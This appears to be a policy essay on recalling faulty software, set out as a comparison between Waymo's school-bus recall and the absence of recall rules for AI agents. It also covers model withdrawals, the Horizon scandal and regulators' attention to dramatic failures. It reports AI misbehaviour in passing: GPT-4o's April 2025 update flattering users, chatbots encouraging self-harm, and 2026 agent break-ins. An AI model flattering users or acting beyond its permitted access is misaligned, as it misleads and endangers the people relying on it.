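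On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The Straits Times reported that Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, while NHTSA had almost a year afterwards in which reports could accumulate. If there were 10 violations in those two months and 11 in the next 12, for example, most would have followed the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 80%. The totals would help to show whether the rate fell, but NHTSA marked them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

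A rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would be better still. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA asked how many of these encounters each car had had and which software version it was running at the time of each incident. Investigators could use the answers, which are not public, to compare the versions directly.

Waymo's lack of citations is also limited evidence, since it covers only monitored buses over a period that includes the summer holidays. But Austin's school police had issued 20 citations by the start of December 2025, more than one per week of term. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 20 further citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. If the district kept its cameras running and its police kept issuing citations, the lack of any is good evidence that something had improved,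 though the improvement may have come from a later update rather than the one in the recall.

Waymo may also have repaired the fault it described without removing the danger. It linked 12 citations to that fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. The remedy stopped the software from treating a wait behind a school bus as an obstruction. It could not have prevented the January violation, in which the car waited until a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Forty days earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of its remote workers around school buses. The query will cover the causes of the later incidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating separately. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

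Ordinary progress reports on the recall would not have shown any of this, because they track how many vehicles have received the remedy, and Waymo's figure was 100% less than a week into the recall. NHTSA had reason to doubt the fix only because the school districts were still counting incidents. If Austin's cameras had stopped recording in November 2025, the fix would probably have seemed successful.

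Waymo says it favours more discussion of recall procedures for driving software that companies can update over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. This is reasonable, because a company that improves its software every few weeks fixes many small faults, and a formal recall for each would make the serious ones harder to notice. But without a recall for the school-bus fault, the public would not have had the date of the faulty release, the date of the repair or Waymo's account of the cause, and outsiders could not have used that information to judge later violations.

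### The same steps for an AI agent

In the earlier example of 300 small businesses, a shared bookkeeping model starts misreading invoices after an update. If the developer noticed three months later, it could send out a corrected version that evening, much as Waymo did, but almost nothing else in the recall procedure would apply.

| Step | Robotaxi | AI agent in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | unreasonable risk to safety | no general standard |
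| List of those affected | vehicles and software versions | scattered among developers, software suppliers and customers |
| Notice | to NHTSA within five working days, then published | no general duty to tell users about a fault |
| Remedy | an update to the whole fleet | an update, if the developer still controls the model |
| Completion | quarterly reports, and a recall query if doubts arise | no required check |

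The standard for what counts as a defect is the hardest part to write. An agent that gets 0.2% of its entries wrong is not clearly defective in the way a broken brake is, since human clerks make mistakes too. Developers also find it harder than Waymo did to trace a fault to one cause, because a model's behaviour comes from its whole training. One workable rule would compare each version with the previous one and treat it as defective if it misreads invoices that the old one read correctly, whatever its average error rate. This rule would have caught the school-bus fault, which appeared with the August release, but it would miss faults that every version shares. Those need an absolute limit, such as a ban on sending the police invented witness statements.

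Compiling a list of affected users would require records from several companies. The developer knows which accounts use its model, but many small businesses buy their bookkeeping agent from a software company that rents the model, and the developer may never learn who those businesses are. Food producers have a similar problem, so they pass warnings to wholesalers, who pass them on to shops. That would work for agents if every company in the chain recorded which model version it was running on which dates. The EU is setting up a public database of high-risk AI systems, but it leaves out most of the businesses that use them.

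California's SB 53 requires developers to report the worst incidents to the state, but not to customers. The developer in the example could fix the invoice fault in its next release and describe the change as better document handling, which would give the 300 businesses no reason to check their books.

The completion check should cover whether the update works, as well as whether customers have it. The developer can run the misread invoices again, which takes minutes and shows whether that exact fault has gone. As with the school buses, the repair might leave related errors in place, and finding those requires checking new work. If the developer claims that the update has cut the error rate to below 0.02%, the rule of thumb for zero events implies that a reviewer would have to check 15,000 entries without finding a mistake to support the claim, even if she recognised every error. One business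 checking ten entries a day would need about four years. If all 300 businesses checked ten a day and pooled their results, they would need five days. The check is therefore practical, but somebody has to collect the results, as NHTSA does for cars.

### Copies that nobody can update

Developers can replace models that run on their own servers, but some customers deliberately stay on a fixed version because they have tested their systems with it. This is reasonable, since an update can introduce a fault as well as remove one. Developers should still be able to tell these customers when their version has a known problem.

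A developer can't change copies of a model's weights that customers have already downloaded. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released an open model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again elsewhere, and the model stayed in circulation. The team had no list of who held copies, and nobody was required to return them.

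Users also alter open models by training them further or compressing them to run on smaller computers. A fault in the original may survive these changes or disappear, so a notice naming the faulty version would leave many people unsure whether it applied to theirs. Hosting sites could reduce the problem by warning users. Some open models are already available only to people who log in and accept conditions, which gives the site a list of accounts to contact. The site could also mark a faulty model on its page and on the pages of models that declare it as their source. These warnings would help careful users, but they would miss people who copied the file from someone else and would not stop people who want the model for its faults.

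### Who has withdrawn AI models, and why

Developers can remove a model quickly when they want to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, though no authority had ordered it to. The company said it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept the flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release measurements looked good and did not track flattery.

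The fault lasted only three days, partly because people could easily see the flattery and post examples. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at copying account numbers, the company could still have gone back to the old version but would have had little reason to do so.

Governments have forced withdrawals too, mostly under laws written for other purposes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with new privacy information and controls. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid's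 system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The company had stopped using it in 2020, so the order came too late to protect those customers.

The closest legal equivalent to a recall is in the EU's AI Act. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. For high-risk systems, national authorities can demand similar steps. Once the rules for those systems apply, a provider that finds its system breaks them will also have to correct, withdraw or disable it and tell the companies using it. In the AI Act, a recall means getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. A US vehicle recall normally repairs the car and leaves it in use, which is what most customers of a faulty bookkeeping agent would want.

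Security advisories come closer to a recall. These public notices identify a program with a security weakness, the affected versions and the version that fixes it, and other software can then search a company's computers for the old versions. If attackers are known to be using a weakness, US civilian agencies must fix it by a set date. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

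These notices are meant for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They don't cover an agent that misreads invoices with no attacker involved, and neither does the US definition of a control incident. Extending the format would be fairly easy, since it already has fields for products and versions. It would need a date field so that a business could tell which past records the faulty version might have affected.

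### Records that stay wrong

A recall changes how a product behaves in the future. That is nearly enough when a robotaxi illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone, because there is no harm to repair. If the car does hit someone, the victim has to seek compensation separately, through an insurer or a court.

An agent's mistakes often remain after the agent has been fixed. Suppose each of the 300 businesses processes 500 invoices a month, and 2% of them are in the format that the model misreads. After three months there are 9,000 wrong entries. The new version reads the format correctly, but it has no record that the old entries are wrong, and it will use them to pay suppliers and prepare tax returns. Replacing the model could even make the wrong entries harder to find, since a company that hears the fault has been fixed may stop looking for them.

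Repairing the records takes a separate search. The developer has to say when the faulty version was in use and what it got wrong. Each business then lists the entries its agent made in that period, compares them with the original invoices and corrects any errors. A business that deleted its logs after 30 days could list only the last month's entries, about a third of the total, and would have to check every invoice from the two months before. Restoring a backup is rarely a good alternative, because it would also erase three months of correct work.

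The wrong entries may have spread by then. The business may have underpaid a supplier, a bank may have refused a loan because of the accounts, and a tax office may have sent a penalty notice. The business can correct its own ledger but has to ask the others to correct their records. Some actions can't be reversed. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's medical record, and the only way to correct a false tip is to tell the police it was false.

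In the UK's Horizon scandal, faulty accounting software at the Post Office showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, many of them for theft or false accounting. Correcting the software did not undo the convictions. Courts overturned some on appeal, one case at a time, until Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed most of the rest.

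Regulators can order this kind of repair where a single company holds the records. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required the bank Wells Fargo to pay more than $2 billion to customers for errors that affected about 16 million accounts, including misapplied loan payments. The bank had to find and refund the customers, who did not need to notice the loss or complain. This is the right remedy when an agent takes one dollar from each of 10,000 people. The faulty bookkeeping model's 9,000 errors, however, are in the files of 300 businesses, and no regulator has the power to order a search of them all. Only the developer knows that the errors share a cause. At a minimum, it should have to tell the businesses what went wrong and between which dates, even if it has already fixed the model.

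## How dramatic events shape oversight

Officials cannot investigate every failure, so they have to choose which ones to pursue. One television report of a Waymo car driving around a school bus led NHTSA to open an investigation. A single wrong account number in a ledger would be unlikely to prompt one, even if the model that entered it was making the same mistake at 300 businesses. Psychologists, legal scholars and political scientists have tried to explain such choices.

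### Three theories of attention

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose the first, because it is easier to think of words that begin with K, but K is more common as the third letter.

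Crashes are easy to recall. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues argue in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026) that isolated incidents strongly affect how safe people think self-driving cars are, even if such incidents are rare.

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the idea from individuals to whole societies. In what they call an availability cascade, each person who repeats a claim about a danger makes it easier for others to recall, and so to believe. Some people repeat the claim, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they don't want to seem callous. Campaigners, companies and journalists can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a well-chosen case. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is the alarm over chemical waste buried under Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. They thought the alarm went well beyond the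 evidence of harm.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters change policy, defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or is a sign of worse to come, is concentrated in one place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress took just over a year to pass an oil pollution law that it had been debating for more than a decade. Birkland also found that disasters do more to change policy when an organised group already has proposals ready.

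| Theory | A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | An agent makes 1,000 small accounting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | people remember it and overestimate how often it happens | people can think of no example and underestimate how often it happens |
| Availability cascade | footage spreads and doubters keep quiet | nothing spreads unless somebody combines the errors into one story |
| Focusing event | officials take up the issue, especially if a group is pressing them | officials have no date or place to respond to |

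The Santa Monica collision fits Birkland's definition well, although the girl's injuries were minor. The accounting errors may cost more in total, but they meet almost none of his conditions.

### Experiments on blame for crashes

People may also judge the same crash differently when a machine was driving. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *From Trolley to Autonomous Vehicle*, gave 120 US adults a story about a car and a pedestrian. Participants who read that a self-driving car was at fault held the manufacturer and the government more responsible than those who read about a human driver did. This is partly unavoidable because a car without a driver leaves fewer people to blame.

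In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 967 trial judges in the US and Canada about a taxi that had struck a pedestrian. The defendant was the same in both versions, but some judges read that a person was driving and others that the taxi drove itself. In one study, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and the pedestrian, and they assigned more to the taxi when it drove itself. In the other, 436 judges set compensation for identical injuries, and they awarded more when the taxi drove itself.

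Other experiments suggest that the difference depends on the details of the crash. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2024), participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver in five of six scenarios, but blamed the human driver much more in the sixth. A follow-up experiment linked the reversal to how easily a human driver could have foreseen the danger.

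Zhang and colleagues also found that blame depended on the circumstances. Their participants read nine stories in which a car crossed the center line, for instance to avoid a pedestrian, and then crashed or nearly crashed. When crossing the line was illegal (152 participants), they blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers. When it was legal (129 participants), the difference in blame depended on how urgent the situation was.

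The results conflict most when a person and a machine share the driving. Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian after both of its drivers made a mistake. In a study of 382 people, participants rated the blame and responsibility of a fully automated car, or its maker, at 75.6 on a 100-point scale. The rating fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to monitor the machine and to 48.5 when the machine monitored a human. People blamed the human driver more than the machine in all five of the team's studies, but the gap ranged from about 17 points in the first two to 2.6 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

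Young (2022), in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, describes another study in which people mostly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even for crashes the driver could not reasonably have avoided. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. The studies used different stories and questions, so treating any one result as the general rule would be unwise.

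Most of the evidence suggests that people judge a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel at least as harshly as a human driver. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, a study of 396 people, found that participants put much of the blame on the manufacturer and the government, and blamed the government more when the crash was severe. Officials who expect this have a reason to respond to severe crashes first, even if minor ones do more harm in total.

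All of these experiments are about crashes, so applying their results to office work is a guess. An employee who approves an AI agent's payments resembles the human monitor in a partly automated car, and may take some of the blame for the agent's errors. If so, her employer may retrain her and never examine the model.

### News reports and incident databases

An accounting error would not easily enter the public record either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that a harmful event must pass to enter a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

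An incident must pass six filters to enter the database, and the chances of passing each one multiply. If a fatal robotaxi crash had a 95% chance at each filter, it would have a 74% chance of entering the database. An accounting error with a 50% chance at each filter would have a 1.6% chance.

The two main databases collect news reports differently. Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to come across one. The OECD's monitor gathers clusters of news articles automatically and sorts them with language models, a process that can admit events in which nothing went wrong. For example, its entry *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* covers a company's warning that businesses were adopting AI agents too quickly. The monitor lists it as a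 hazard, although the news coverage reported no harm.

The number of articles attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database is a poor guide to how much attention the press paid it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific volunteer often submits many of the articles about an incident. One volunteer described stopping when new articles no longer added anything, or when they ran out of time.

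*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that system failures, privacy and security, and the way people interact with AI all received little press coverage. The study did not measure how much harm each category caused, so it cannot show whether the coverage was out of proportion to the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that its data probably undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

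The closest thing to a measurement of the gap between incidents and reports of them concerns chatbots, not agents. *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates that when US users sought help about suicide or self-harm, chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and six of those 12 were safety tests or general stories rather than individual cases.

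The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other chatbots and count bad replies rather than injuries. But the trends differ as well as the totals. Matching entries rose sixfold, while the estimated share of these conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%.

### The Post Office's accounting software

The Horizon scandal at the British Post Office shows that a political response to software harm can take years, even when the harm is well documented. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, a faulty system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for the false shortfalls the system produced. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, had to pay £36,000 that she did not owe and was convicted of false accounting.

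Each subpostmaster saw only one branch's accounts. Many later said the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that several senior people at the Post Office had known the original version of Horizon could make errors.

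The Post Office inquiry put the number of convictions at about 1,000, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. It also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the faulty Horizon system. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
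| 2003 | The Post Office ends the contract of Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales who disputes a shortfall |
| May 2009 | The trade magazine Computer Weekly publishes the stories of seven subpostmasters |
| 2009 | Bates founds the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance |
| 2013 | Investigators hired by the Post Office report defects in Horizon |
| 2015 | The run of Horizon convictions ends |
| December 2019 | The High Court rules that Horizon's defects could cause shortfalls |
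| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions |
| 1–4 January 2024 | ITV broadcasts the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* |
| 10 January 2024 | The government announces a law to quash the convictions |
| May 2024 | Parliament passes it |

More than 10 million people watched the drama in the first week of January, according to City AM. The government promised a law six days after the last episode, more than 14 years after Computer Weekly's first report and four years after the High Court's ruling. The drama revealed little that the courts had not already established, and the public inquiry had been hearing evidence since 2022. But it had taught viewers about the case, and ministers were aware of this.

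The drama alone doesn't explain the law. The 2019 ruling made it much easier for ministers to justify quashing hundreds of convictions at once, and an election was due within about a year. Bates's group had also spent more than a decade collecting cases and taking the Post Office to court. The group's role fits Birkland's finding about organised groups, although the event that focused attention was a television programme about harm done years earlier.

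The repair was also incomplete after the Post Office scandal drew attention. By the end of January 2026, the law had quashed 611 convictions and three compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). The police set up a national criminal investigation in May 2024. They have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and may need up to five extra years unless they get more money, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. In July 2026, a government department was still reviewing about 100 of its own prosecutions, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

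Horizon's victims lost businesses, savings and sometimes their freedom, so they had far more reason to fight than 10,000 customers who each lose one dollar to an agent. The victims still struggled to prove a common cause. The customers would too, and none of them would campaign for 20 years over a dollar. The Post Office also protected itself by defending its software in court, so part of the delay did not come from a lack of drama. A company whose agent has made costly mistakes might do the same.

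### When attention to a rare event is reasonable

Officials can have good reason to react strongly to one robotaxi error, because robotaxis in a fleet run the same software and others may make the same error. When a human driver passes a stopped school bus, we learn little about other drivers, but NHTSA could reasonably suspect other cases after seeing one video of a robotaxi doing so.

How much one event should worry officials depends on how many chances it had to happen. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a fleet has a fault that makes its cars pass one stopped bus in 100. Without the fault, the cars pass one in 10,000. If officials learn that at least one car passed a bus, and the fleet has had only 100 encounters with stopped buses, the chance of a fault rises to 88%. If the fleet has had 10,000 encounters, the chance rises only to 15%, because even a fleet without the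 fault would probably have passed a bus by then. A shocking video would look the same in both cases, so officials who react to it without asking about the number of encounters may well be biased.

This defence of attention to crashes applies equally to quiet errors when many users share the cause. One misread invoice could reveal a fault in a model that 300 businesses use, and with it thousands of wrong entries. Officials act on shared faults more often in robotaxis, partly because they hear about robotaxi failures. The severity of crashes also justifies some of the difference, since most people would rather lose money than see a child injured, but it can't justify ignoring financial losses altogether.

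The agent break-ins of 2026 show that dramatic software failures can prompt action quickly. Within months, US agencies had published guidance on control incidents and Australia had planned mandatory reporting. Both measures mainly address the kind of event officials had just seen, in which an agent goes somewhere or does something it shouldn't. They are less suited to failures that are harder to notice, such as a wrong account number, although logs that a company keeps in case of a break-in could also help reviewers find ordinary mistakes.

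### Comparing attention with harm

Governments could look for neglected harms by comparing how much work officials put into each kind of failure with how much damage it does:

*attention ratio = official hours spent ÷ estimated harm*

The hours would include investigations, hearings and the drafting of rules. Harm could be measured in dollars, since governments already assign a monetary value to injuries when they estimate the cost of crashes.

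For example, suppose one type of robotaxi crash causes $2 million of harm a year and officials spend 4,000 hours on it, or two hours per $1,000 of harm. Suppose also that the faulty bookkeeping model's 9,000 wrong entries cost $100 each to find and correct, or $900,000 in total, and officials spend nine hours reading a complaint about them. That is 0.01 hours per $1,000, or 1/200 as much. If the estimate of the bookkeeping harm were ten times too high, officials would still spend 20 times as many hours per dollar of harm on the crashes.

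Officials shouldn't try to make the ratios equal, because an hour spent on crashes may prevent more harm than an hour spent on invoices. The ratio can also make successful oversight look excessive, since robotaxi crashes may cause little harm partly because of the attention they get. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove neglect.

The larger difficulty is estimating the harm. If officials count only reported losses, a failure that nobody notices will seem harmless. *A pragmatic classification framework* advises against giving an estimate when the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100. That would leave the ratio blank for many errors by AI agents until somebody audited a random sample of the agents' work. Officials could publish the blanks alongside the ratios to show legislators which harms nobody has measured.
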